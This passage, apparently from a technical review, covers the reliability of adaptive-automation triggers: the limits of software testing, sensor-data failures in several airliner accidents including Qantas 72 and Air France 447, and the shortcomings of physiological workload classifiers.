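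Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They calculate that an observer who initially knows nothing about a program, and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of another *t* hours without one at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To be more confident than this, the observer needs grounds other than the test.

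Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from one experimental program, which failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and only another long test can show that they haven't.

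For a trigger, the limit affects missed and false reallocations differently. A trigger can miss a reallocation only in an emergency, so the relevant measure is the probability of failure per emergency, and testers can simulate emergencies one after another. If a trigger responds correctly to 30,000 suitably varied cases, the upper bound on that probability is 1 in 10,000, and at one case a minute the test takes three weeks. A false reallocation can happen at any moment of ordinary operation, so the tests also have to cover a very large number of uneventful hours.

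Faster computers have made large simulations much easier to run. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this but say that it becomes more important to know whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the software's answers does so correctly.

### Evidence from design and experience

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone. They also cite careful development, mathematical proof and the record of similar products. It would be unreasonable to ignore this evidence, but people disagree about how much it adds to testing.

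A strong operating record takes years of use to build. The telephone switches of the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A new trigger has no such record, so its developers can point only to their earlier products. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

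A proof can establish that a program matches a formal description, but that description may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a proof that the relief-valve program obeys its 30-second rule would not reveal the dangerous pump failure.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them does, but often not the improvement of several orders of magnitude that critical systems need. They disagree with engineers who take this as a reason to stop attaching probabilities to design faults, and with others who have used it to defend DO-178B, the aviation software standard, which accepts evidence of good practice instead of a measured failure rate. They reply that arguing one set of practices is safer than another already involves a claim about probabilities, which is better made openly. They also deny having set a fixed limit on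 what anyone can demonstrate, because a protection system of a few lines of code is very different from a national air traffic network. Ashmore (2014) takes a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, concluding that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in others. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand it, and a developer who merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

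The best argument for design evidence is that it supports a claim about the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, good practice is evidence for this probability rather than for any particular failure rate, because it aims to leave no faults at all. This is useful over a long service life. If there is a 99% chance that a trigger contains no dangerous fault, the chance that it ever fails dangerously is at most 1%, however long the fleet flies. A program with an ordinary failure rate would have to fail less than once in 10 billion hours to do as well over 100 million flying hours.

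The 99% is much harder to justify. By the formula above, a developer with no other evidence would need 98 successful projects in a row. Experience also gives reason for caution. In his slides for a June 2025 workshop, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observes that the expensive analyses used to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

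### Programs written by separate teams

If identical programs fail together, an obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs and combine the programs' outputs by voting. Engineers call this N-version programming. Voting could then handle software faults, provided that the programs fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of the same program fail independently by running 27 of them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that a version failed on average on 0.07% of the inputs. Two versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

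This can happen even when programmers don't copy one another, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose every version is always right on the same 99% of inputs but has a 7% chance of being wrong on each of the remaining 1%. Its average failure rate is 0.07%, the same as in the experiment. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together on about one input in two million. But their failures are concentrated on the same hard inputs, so they fail together on about one in 20,000, a hundred times as often.

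The experiments caused a dispute about their credibility. Butler and Finelli set it aside and asked what any such experiment could establish. An experiment provides data only if the programs fail together often enough to be observed, and such programs are much less reliable than the ones an aircraft needs. The result therefore can't be applied directly to very reliable software. But supporters of the method can't demonstrate independence in very reliable software either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures.

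N-version programming is still useful. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments suggest that several versions together are more reliable than one alone, but by much less than if they failed independently. NATS uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radio and radar, and said cost was the main obstacle to doing so more widely. A second team might well have caught the Deauville error. However, the supplier said its programmers missed the step partly because the code had become more complex than expected, and another team would have faced the same difficulty. Separate versions also do not protect against a mistake in their shared requirements. If both teams had followed an instruction to shut down whenever a plan made no sense, one such plan could still have stopped both programs.

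### When the trigger is a trained model

Some triggers have no written rule to check. For example, nobody can write down exactly what overload looks like in a pilot's heart rate, eye movements and control inputs, so developers train a machine-learning model to detect it. They collect examples, label each one "overloaded" or "not overloaded", and adjust the model until its answers mostly match the labels.

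The distinction between coding errors and requirements errors is hard to apply to a trained model. The NATS investigators could compare the guide with the program and find the missing step, but a trained model has no line of code that corresponds to "ignore a high heart rate caused by heat". If it gets such a case wrong, the cause may be too few examples, bad labels or the training method, and there is no complete specification defining the right answer.

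A developer can hope that a short conventional program contains no faults, but this argument from perfection also fails for a model that misclassifies some of its test cases. The central question is therefore the model's error rate, and measuring it is subject to the same limit on testing.

Test results predict performance only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Littlewood and Strigini gave this warning about conventional software in 1993, and added that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The condition is harder to meet with a trained model, because the training examples also determine the rule it follows.

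Suppose the overload model makes no mistakes on 30,000 test cases, all recorded on daytime flights. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is then 1 in 10,000, but only for daytime flights. If 1% of its decisions in service come from night flights, and it gets half of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 1 in 200, or 50 times the bound. A million more daytime cases would tighten the bound without revealing the problem. Retraining the model on night flights produces a new model, whose daytime performance needs testing again, just as the 2021 rewrite of FPRSA-R needed its own record.

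In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA expects developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions adequately. It also expects the finished system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the defined limits. Such monitoring would catch the night flights if the developers had thought to include light levels among the conditions. An unusual combination of ordinary values is harder to detect. Every field in the flight plan that stopped FPRSA-R was valid, so a check on each field separately would have passed it.

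## Bad data that sets off the wrong reallocation

Wrong measurements can make a trigger reallocate a task at the wrong moment, even when its hardware is sound and its program matches its specification. Airliner accidents are the best place to study this, since flight recorders often preserve both the false reading and the computers' response to it. In the accidents below, each system applied a critical-event rule to sensor data, and the result changed what the automation did or who was flying. Like NATS's flight-plan software, though, these systems were not adaptive automation in the full sense.

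### Five kinds of bad input

Aircraft computers usually send a measurement with a validity flag, a short code that marks the value as normal or unusable. If a sensor fails and its flag changes, the receiving computer can ignore the value or switch to another source. The dangerous errors are wrong values that are still flagged as normal.

The examples in the table use an invented trigger that takes control when an aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground. In each one, the aircraft is at 2,000 feet.

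| Kind of bad input | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | No reading, or a reading flagged as unusable | The flag |
| Brief spike | 2,000, then 40, then 2,000 again within a second | The impossible jump |
| Stale value | The reading stays at 2,000 while the aircraft descends to 400 | The age of the value |
| Plausible but false value | A steady 450 | Another source of information |
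| Mistaken human entry | The pilot sets the wrong air pressure, so the altimeter reads too low | Another source, or a second person |

The stale value causes a missed trigger, and the spike and the steady 450 cause false ones.

A mistaken entry is hard to catch because the computer receives a legitimate command. Inagaki recounts that in 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3° but had not selected the right mode, so the computer applied their entry as 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3° descent loses only about 800 feet per minute. The crew did not notice the difference before the aircraft hit a mountain.

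### Turkish Airlines 1951: a height of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

The false input came from one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's journey to the ground and back. The autothrottle, the computer that sets engine thrust, normally used the left altimeter and switched to the right one only if the left one flagged its own reading as unusable. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and flagged it as normal, so the autothrottle kept using it. Tests of the equipment never established why the reading was wrong. The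 manufacturer suggested that the signal might have passed directly from the transmitting side to the receiving side.

The autothrottle is designed to reduce thrust to idle just before touchdown, when four conditions are met: the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one. The false height met only the first condition, so it had no effect on thrust for most of the flight. On the approach, the crew set the flaps to 15, and when the aircraft left 2,000 feet to descend to the runway, the last condition was also met. The autothrottle then cut both engines to idle, as its designers intended for an aircraft about to touch down.

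The autopilot in use took its height from the right-hand altimeter, which was correct. As the speed fell, it kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping line that a radio beam marks down to the runway. The autothrottle had in effect stopped holding the selected 144 knots, which left that task to the pilots without their knowing it.

The pilots had several indications, but none identified the fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet while the first officer's showed the correct height. Landing gear warnings had sounded during the descent, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". RETARD, the name of the landing mode, appeared on both displays. But the red flag for a failed altimeter did not appear, and the pilots' manuals did not explain what a false height would do to the autothrottle. The approach also hid the problem, because air traffic control had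 brought the aircraft onto the glide path from above. The aircraft therefore had to slow down and descend, and pilots expect idle thrust during that manoeuvre.

The speed fell below 144 knots at 750 feet. In the next 24 seconds the frame of the airspeed display changed colour and flashed, but the crew were still working through the landing checklist. They did not react until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward at once. Then the captain took over, the first officer's push apparently stopped, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the levers were fully forward, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet of height left. The levers had been at idle for about 1 minute 40 seconds, according to FlightGlobal.

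*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Dutch Safety Board, treats the accident as an "automation surprise", the usual term for automation doing something its users did not order. In 2004, Boeing's safety review board had discussed two flights on which negative radio heights set off the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because the pilots had enough warnings to step in. Experience seemed to support this conclusion, as the Dutch Safety Board (2010) acknowledges that before the accident, crews with similar altimeter problems had always managed to solve them.

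The Board nevertheless thought that Boeing should have analysed the effects further and told pilots about them. Boeing answered that it could not write a useful checklist for a failure that set off no alert, and that banning use of the autothrottle after such a failure would deprive crews of a working backup. These reasons explain why there was no checklist, but they do not justify saying nothing, because Boeing was relying on pilots to catch a false trigger that it had not told them could occur. Boeing's evidence was also incomplete, since recorded flight data showed several times as many false heights as pilots had reported. Two Turkish Airlines crews who met the problem shortly before the accident did not report it, because it did not recur on the ground or on the flight home.

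### Qantas 72: a spike at the wrong moment

Comparing the two altimeters would have exposed the false height at Amsterdam. But on Qantas flight 72, on 7 October 2008, false data reached the controls even though the Airbus A330 carried three data units and compared them continually.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply other computers with speed, altitude and attitude, began to send brief false values, including for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. The true angle was about 2.3°, but the unit sent repeated spikes of 50.6° and flagged them as valid. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit had probably attached the label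 for one quantity to the value of another.

The flight control computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one unit differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they excluded it for the rest of the flight. To control the aircraft, however, they used the average of units 1 and 2. Airbus had a good reason for not using the middle value. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both could be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the sensor on the left. A filter was meant to keep spikes out of the average:

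1. If unit 1 or 2 jumps away from the middle value, the computer holds its last good result for 1.2 seconds.
2. When that time is up, it takes one new average of units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3.
3. It then returns to normal averaging and limits how fast the result can change.

A single spike does no harm because it ends before step 2. On this flight, a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. The computer averaged 50.6° and 2.3° to get about 26°. An aircraft at that angle would be close to stalling, so two protective functions together moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down. The limit in step 3, which normally softens false jumps, prolonged the error by letting the 26° value fall only gradually after the spike ended. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on his sidestick had no effect.

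The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The crew had about two minutes' notice that something was wrong. The autopilot disconnected, the captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated, and warnings of a stall and of excessive speed kept sounding, although the aircraft was near neither. A message reported a fault in the part of the unit that measures attitude, but none concerned the part that supplied the angle of attack or suggested a problem with the flight controls. The captain distrusted his display and flew by the other instruments. The investigators judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate, so the crew monitored the automation well and still could not prevent the wrong action.

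Redundant computers did not prevent it either. Each flight control computer had two channels that checked each other, running software that separate teams had written from the same specification. The channels disagreed because they read the data at slightly different moments, so after the pitch-down the system transferred elevator control from the first computer to a second. The second computer applied the same rule to data from the same faulty unit and pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later.

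The accident required a fault in the data unit, the false values it produced and a weakness in the filter. The ATSB could not determine what triggered the fault, though a particle strike remained possible. The fault had appeared only three times in 128 million hours of unit operation. The filter's weakness had affected an aircraft's flight path only once in 28 million flight hours, within the certification limit for an effect of this severity. The reviews, simulations and tests of 1991 and 1992 had not revealed this weakness. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that incorrect data from any one unit cannot affect it.

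### Air France 447: a handover to an unprepared crew

A computer can also refuse doubtful data and return the task to the crew. The same type of aircraft did this eight months later.

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the A330's probes, and at 02:10:05 the measured speeds became inconsistent. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight control system rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and changed to a mode with fewer protections. The Flight Safety Foundation described the system as "reacting as designed".

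The trigger was correct, because the speeds were unreliable. But the rule did not include a check on whether the crew were ready. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, in slight turbulence and with fewer protections than usual.

The pilots noticed that the airspeed readings had been lost, and one of them said so about ten seconds after the disconnection, but they did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot flying raised the nose beyond 10°, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, which would have shown most clearly that the wing had stalled. The captain returned after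 a minute and a half and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

Most of the causes that BEA lists concern what the crew did or failed to do. That is a fair account of the last four minutes, but a rule that returns control to people relies on their being able to take it. The icing caused the airspeed readings to disagree only temporarily, but the pilots' first reactions to the handover put the aircraft into a stall that continued after the readings agreed again.

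### The 737 MAX: authority on one sensor

MCAS, an automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX, originally used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. When that sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.

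Like the autothrottle at Amsterdam, the original MCAS relied on one source of data when a second was available that could have revealed the error. A false reading had worse consequences with MCAS because the system could act on the same error repeatedly.

### Checks on a single reading

A range check rejects values that cannot be true. It would not have helped at Amsterdam, because −8 feet is close to what a radio altimeter shows on the runway. Qantas 72 had a range check, but it came too late in the calculation. The flight control computers switched off stall protection, one of the two functions that pushed the nose down, if the angle they were using was outside −10° to +30°. They applied this limit to the average, which passed at 26°. Applying it to each unit's reading would have rejected the 50.6° value.

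A rate check rejects changes that are physically impossible. An airliner cannot slow from 275 knots to 60 in a few seconds or lose 2,000 feet between two readings. Boeing told airlines that the altimeter at Amsterdam had suddenly switched to the false value at nearly 2,000 feet, although the flight recorder also showed false readings earlier in the flight. After such a jump, the false value may be steady and pass every later rate check, so the designer has to decide how long the system should distrust the sensor and what it should use in the meantime. One answer was the 1.2-second hold on the A330, which deliberately used a stale value. A stale value is safe for about as long as the true value is unlikely to change much.

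### Comparing sensors

Comparing two sensors of the same kind can reveal errors in either one. From 2006, Boeing installed software in new 737s that blocked the autothrottle's landing mode when the two radio heights differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this software because they had another manufacturer's autothrottle. Regulators did not require it on the older aircraft that could use it. Turkish Airlines had received 52 aircraft of this type, and only the last 12 came with the comparison, so the same false height could affect aircraft in one fleet differently. The Dutch Safety Board found in tests that even the new software did not always prevent the unwanted landing mode.

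As with two computers, a disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is right. With a third sensor, the computer can use the middle value. If three sensors give 2.3°, 2.4° and 50.6°, the average is 18.4°, but the middle value is 2.4°. One wrong sensor cannot pull the middle value outside the range of the two good ones, however large its error.

Two faulty sensors can set off the wrong reallocation if they are wrong in the same way. Suppose the hypothetical 500-foot trigger uses three radio altimeters, and ice has affected the antennas of two of them, A and B, while the aircraft is at 2,000 feet.

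| Altimeter | Reading | Difference from the middle value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 310 feet | 20 feet |
| B | 330 feet | 0 feet |
| C | 2,000 feet | 1,670 feet |

The middle value is 330 feet, so the computer takes control of a safe aircraft. If the system also excludes any altimeter that differs from the middle value by more than 100 feet, it excludes C, the only correct one. A and B agree to within 20 feet, so every later comparison between them passes. The operator sees a message that altimeter C has failed, which is a reason to disregard the one correct reading. A plain average would have been 880 feet and would not have triggered the takeover, but only by luck. If the aircraft had been at 330 feet and A and B had stuck at about 2,000, both the middle value and the average would have been too high, and the computer would have missed the emergency.

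Sensors that go wrong independently seldom agree like this. If A and B each gave a random height between 0 and 2,500 feet, they would be within 100 feet of each other about 8% of the time. When two false readings agree, a shared cause is likely. Airbus's designers knew that the A330's computers would reject a correct angle of attack if the other two were wrong by similar amounts, but they considered a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". Such an estimate doesn't hold if something affects both sensors at once, as the ice probably did on flight 447.

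### Estimates from different physics

A cause that corrupts three sensors of one kind may not affect sensors of another kind. At Amsterdam, the pressure altimeter, which needs no radio signal, showed about 2,000 feet when the throttles closed. The land there is flat and close to sea level, so a computer that combined the pressure altitude with a terrain database would have had strong evidence that the −8 feet reading was wrong.

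A similar check is possible for airspeed. At a constant angle of attack, a wing's lift is proportional to the square of the airspeed. If flight 447 had slowed from 275 knots to 60, its lift would have dropped to (60/275)², or about 5% of its previous value. The aircraft would have been almost in free fall, which its accelerometers would have registered immediately. A computer can also use this relationship to estimate the airspeed from the aircraft's weight, angle of attack and measured acceleration. Ice in the pitot probes does not affect this estimate.

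Such estimates can also be wrong, because the weight may be slightly off and the angle-of-attack sensors can fail too. The check easily detects an error of 215 knots but might miss one of 10 knots, because the designer has to allow for the estimate's inaccuracy. An estimate may also be accurate enough to show that a sensor is wrong but too inaccurate to replace it. In that case the computer can only stop relying on the sensor, and a person may have to take over the task.

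### The price of a stricter check

A check that compares two sensors needs a limit on how far they may differ, because even healthy sensors never agree perfectly. The table below uses the 737's landing mode as an example again, with invented figures. In this example, the difference between two healthy radio altimeters follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7 feet, and the computer compares them once per landing. In the last column, one altimeter is correct and the other, which the autothrottle uses, reads too low by the full amount the limit allows.

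| Largest difference allowed | Landings on which healthy altimeters fail the check | Height at which a false reading can still close the throttles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | About 1 in 7 | 37 feet |
| 20 feet | About 1 in 230 | 47 feet |
| 30 feet | About 1 in 55,000 | 57 feet |

A stricter limit reduces the effect a false reading can have, but it also makes the automation decline to act more often when nothing is wrong, and each time the task passes to the pilot. More accurate sensors would reduce both wrong actions and unnecessary handovers. With the same sensors, the designer can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

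How strict the check should be depends on what the operator has to do after a handover. A 737 pilot can close the throttles by hand if they have not closed for landing, so an occasional unnecessary handover does little harm. The revised MCAS can stop working whenever its sensors disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The check in NATS's flight-plan software was also strict, but the handover overwhelmed the staff.

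The choice was harder on the A330. If the flight control computers had excluded a data unit at its first spike, instead of waiting a second, Qantas 72 would not have pitched down. But they would then also have excluded a unit for the rest of the flight after a harmless glitch. A second glitch, in another unit, would have left them with only one source and nothing to compare it with. They would have had to rely on that source, as the original MCAS relied on its single sensor, or turn off some of the aircraft's protections, as they did on flight 447.

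## Errors in judging the operator's state

No instrument measures an operator's workload directly. The computer has to infer it from brain activity, heart rate, pupil width, gaze or task performance, all of which also change for other reasons. A trigger that responds to workload, fatigue or attention therefore can't be checked against a second direct measurement, as the false height reading at Amsterdam could have been checked against a second altimeter.

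### From brain waves to a reallocation

Experiments with such triggers go back to the 1990s, when Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built one of the brain-wave systems that Prinzel describes. It was a closed loop, in which the computer's action changed the operator's state and the computer then measured that state again.

In a recent example, van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, used pilots' brain activity to adjust the difficulty of simulated flights. Their system changed how hard the task was, not who performed it, but a trigger for reallocation would need the same steps:

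1. Thirty-two electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity during a two-minute flight. The recording is an electroencephalogram, or EEG.
2. Software cleans the recording. It removes mains interference and frequencies outside 3 to 35 Hz, and tries to separate brain activity from blinks and muscle activity.
3. The software reduces the recording to ten numbers, called features. Most of them give the strength of one type of brain wave at one electrode.
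4. A classifier, which is a model trained on earlier recordings, estimates the pilot's workload from the features.
5. A threshold turns the estimate into "low" or "high".
6. After "high", the next flight is one level easier. After "low", it is one level harder. In adaptive automation, this last step would move a task.

Errors can enter at the first step, when the operator's signals are recorded. Vogl (2026) writes in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that movement, breathing, changes in light and unstable electrodes all disturb these recordings. Cleaning removes only some of the disturbance. A tense jaw, for example, produces electrical activity at some of the same frequencies as the brain, so a filter that blocked it would block brain waves too. Cleaning can also differ between development and use. The developers of the flight trainer cleaned their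 training recordings by hand, but the live system had to do this automatically, and one of its two methods failed. The developers believe the other was sufficient.

Any remaining disturbance carries over into the features. Two of the ten features were versions of an "engagement index", which divides the strength of the fast beta waves by the combined strength of the slower alpha and theta waves. If the beta, alpha and theta strengths are 6, 8 and 4, the index is 6/(8 + 4), or 0.5. If a tense jaw adds 3 to the beta reading, the index rises to 0.75, and the pilot appears 50% more engaged without paying any more attention.

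Even a clean signal can be ambiguous because, as Vogl points out, the same bodily change may reflect workload, stress, fatigue or surprise. The review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots in which brain, heart and skin measurements together explained only 2.2% of the variation in the workload that the pilots reported. The researchers attributed this partly to large differences between pilots and partly to modest differences between the task conditions. Larger differences in workload might have been easier to detect, but a trigger for adaptive automation also has to work when the change is modest.

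Task performance is easier to interpret, but it reveals overload late, partly because people can keep it steady for a while by trying harder. Watching a less important task can help, since operators tend to neglect it first. Inagaki cites a 1999 experiment in which Kaber and Riley used declining performance on a secondary task as an early sign that subjects needed help with the main one. Bodily signals may also give earlier notice, but in a comparison that Vogl cites, heart-rate triggers reallocated tasks more often than performance triggers did, and the benefits varied by task.

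### Differences between people and days

A workload that takes some operators to their limit leaves others with attention to spare. Inagaki therefore warns that an algorithm designed for an "average" operator will suit neither group.

A classifier trained on one person can avoid some of this problem. In *One size does not fit all*, Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025) recorded the heartbeats and pupil widths of three people during five-minute trials of simulated cockpit tasks, collecting between 7 and 11 hours of data from each. Classifiers built for one individual were on average 13% more accurate than those built from everyone's data. Three subjects, some of them members of the research team, are too few to show how large the advantage would be for operators in general. Personalisation would also require each new operator to spend hours supplying labelled examples.

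A personal classifier can also become outdated. The electrodes may sit differently the next day, or the operator may have slept badly or drunk more coffee. In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) wrote that developers constantly had to tune and retune such methods for each individual. Testing on a new day is therefore almost as important as testing on a new person. If a developer trains and tests a classifier on recordings from the same session, the results give little evidence of how well it will work on another day or for another person.

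### What the labels stand for

Nobody knows an operator's true workload, so developers have to label training examples with a substitute, usually the difficulty of the task or the operator's own rating.

Vogl and colleagues tested classifiers on the same recordings using two labels, task difficulty and the subject's rating. The classifiers matched the task difficulty label 70.5% of the time and the subject's rating 80.4% of the time. Each percentage measures only agreement with its own label, so the higher one does not show that the second classifier was better at recognising workload. The task difficulty test also compared only the three easiest levels with the three hardest, leaving out the four in between, which a trigger in service would also have to handle.

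A classifier can also learn to recognise the wrong thing from its labels. In the recordings used to train the flight trainer's classifier, the high-workload trials included an extra listening task. Van Weelden's team acknowledge that the classifier may have learned to detect listening, or the presence of a second task, rather than workload. It would then miss a pilot overloaded by fog.

Vogl suggests that when the evidence does not support a label such as "overloaded", a system could instead predict an observable outcome, such as a late response. Developers could check such predictions against what happened. But serious lapses are rare, so there would be few examples. A correct prediction would also not show that reassigning a task would prevent the lapse.

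### Two live tests on new people

Both problems affected the flight trainer when van Weelden and colleagues tested it on 15 Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots. They had trained the classifier on six other pilots, who flew 12 trials each. Over ten rounds of training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest, its accuracy averaged 78%. But the developers had chosen its ten features from 128 candidates using at most 72 trials, and with so many candidates, some will separate the trials by chance.

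In the live test, each pilot flew five trials at difficulties the system chose and five in a fixed order from easiest to hardest. The system made the flights harder with cloud, fog or a failed instrument, not with a listening task. Flight performance, reported workload and engagement did not differ significantly between the two conditions. For five of the 15 pilots, the classifier gave the same answer on every trial, whatever the difficulty. If that answer was "low", the adaptive session started at level 3, reached level 5 on the third trial and stayed there.

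With only 15 pilots, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Ten of them preferred the adaptive version once the researchers had explained it, partly because it was less predictable. A random order could have had the same appeal. The researchers recommend that future studies include a "sham" condition, in which the difficulty seems to adapt but does not depend on the pilot's brain activity.

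*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) compared a group that saw a display of their own engagement, based on brain waves, with a group that saw an identical display with random values. The average error fell by 7.2 degrees in the first group and 6.9 degrees in the second. Without the second group, improvement from ordinary practice would have looked like a benefit of the feedback. The study did not involve reallocating tasks, but improvement from practice could also be mistaken for a benefit of an untested reallocation trigger.

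Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025), in *Your Eyes Controlled the Game*, ran a larger live test. Players in virtual reality destroyed coloured cubes, and the system adjusted how quickly new ones appeared. Every minute, a classifier used eye movements, pupil width, pulse and skin conductance to estimate whether the game was too easy, just right or too difficult. The researchers compared each estimate with the player's own judgement.

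The classifier's designers first validated it on 74 people by training it on all but one, testing it on the person left out, and repeating this for each person. Its accuracy was 52.3%. In live use with 51 new players, accuracy fell to 36.7% and ranged from 6.2% to 59.4% between individuals. The players rated about 57% of the levels "just right", so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with them more often than the classifier did. However, the designers had deliberately made the classifier more sensitive to the two extremes.

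New people alone cannot explain the drop, because the first test also used people who were not in the classifier's training data. Unlike in the first test, half the live game sessions added mental arithmetic, but the classifier did only slightly worse in those. The live game also adapted to players, which kept them closer to "just right" and left fewer of the extreme cases that are easiest to recognise. Successful adaptation can therefore make an operator's state harder to classify.

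In the simple game, the classifier's adjustments were no better than the players' own, and both led to almost the same final difficulty. With mental arithmetic added, the classifier set a faster pace than the players chose for themselves, with a new cube of the same colour every 1.73 seconds instead of every 1.98. The players hit a slightly smaller share of the cubes at the faster pace, but their scores did not differ significantly once adjusted for difficulty. The researchers conclude that people underestimate their capacity and that a classifier may judge it more objectively. This is possible, because the players seemed to rate levels by how many cubes they missed without fully allowing for the pace. But the classifier also tended to label the game "too easy" too often, which would have sped it up whether or not the players had capacity to spare.

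### Why most triggers can be false

Overload is fairly rare in most jobs, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false triggers. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 5% of time windows. The classifier detects 90% of the overloaded windows, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 90% of the others, which is its specificity. In 1,000 windows:

- The operator is overloaded in 50, and the classifier detects 45 of them.
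- The operator is not overloaded in 950, and the classifier wrongly reports overload in 95 of them.

Out of 1,000 windows, 140 produce a trigger, and 45 of those triggers (about 32%) are correct. With 30-second windows, the computer would take a task away about 17 times an hour, and on about 11 of those occasions the operator would have been coping.

The result depends heavily on how common overload is, even though the classifier stays the same.

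| Share of windows with overload | Share of triggers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

The first row resembles a laboratory test. Half of the flight trainer classifier's training trials had high workload, so its 78% accuracy also comes from a balanced set. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 78% in a cockpit where overload occurred 5% of the time, only about 16% of its triggers would be correct.

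Raising the threshold makes false triggers rarer, but the system then misses more overload. Specificity would have to be about 99.5% for nine out of ten triggers to be correct when the operator is overloaded 5% of the time and sensitivity is still 90%. The system could instead use the classifier only when overload is more likely, such as during an approach in bad weather. If the operator is overloaded in 20% of those periods, 69% of the triggers are correct. This supports combining an event rule with a measurement, as Parasuraman and his co-authors suggested, although the system would then miss any overload outside the chosen periods.

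The harm from a false trigger depends on what the computer does next. Simplifying a display may do little harm, but taking over a task interrupts an operator who was managing it. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* therefore proposes that weak evidence should lead only to further monitoring or a request for confirmation.

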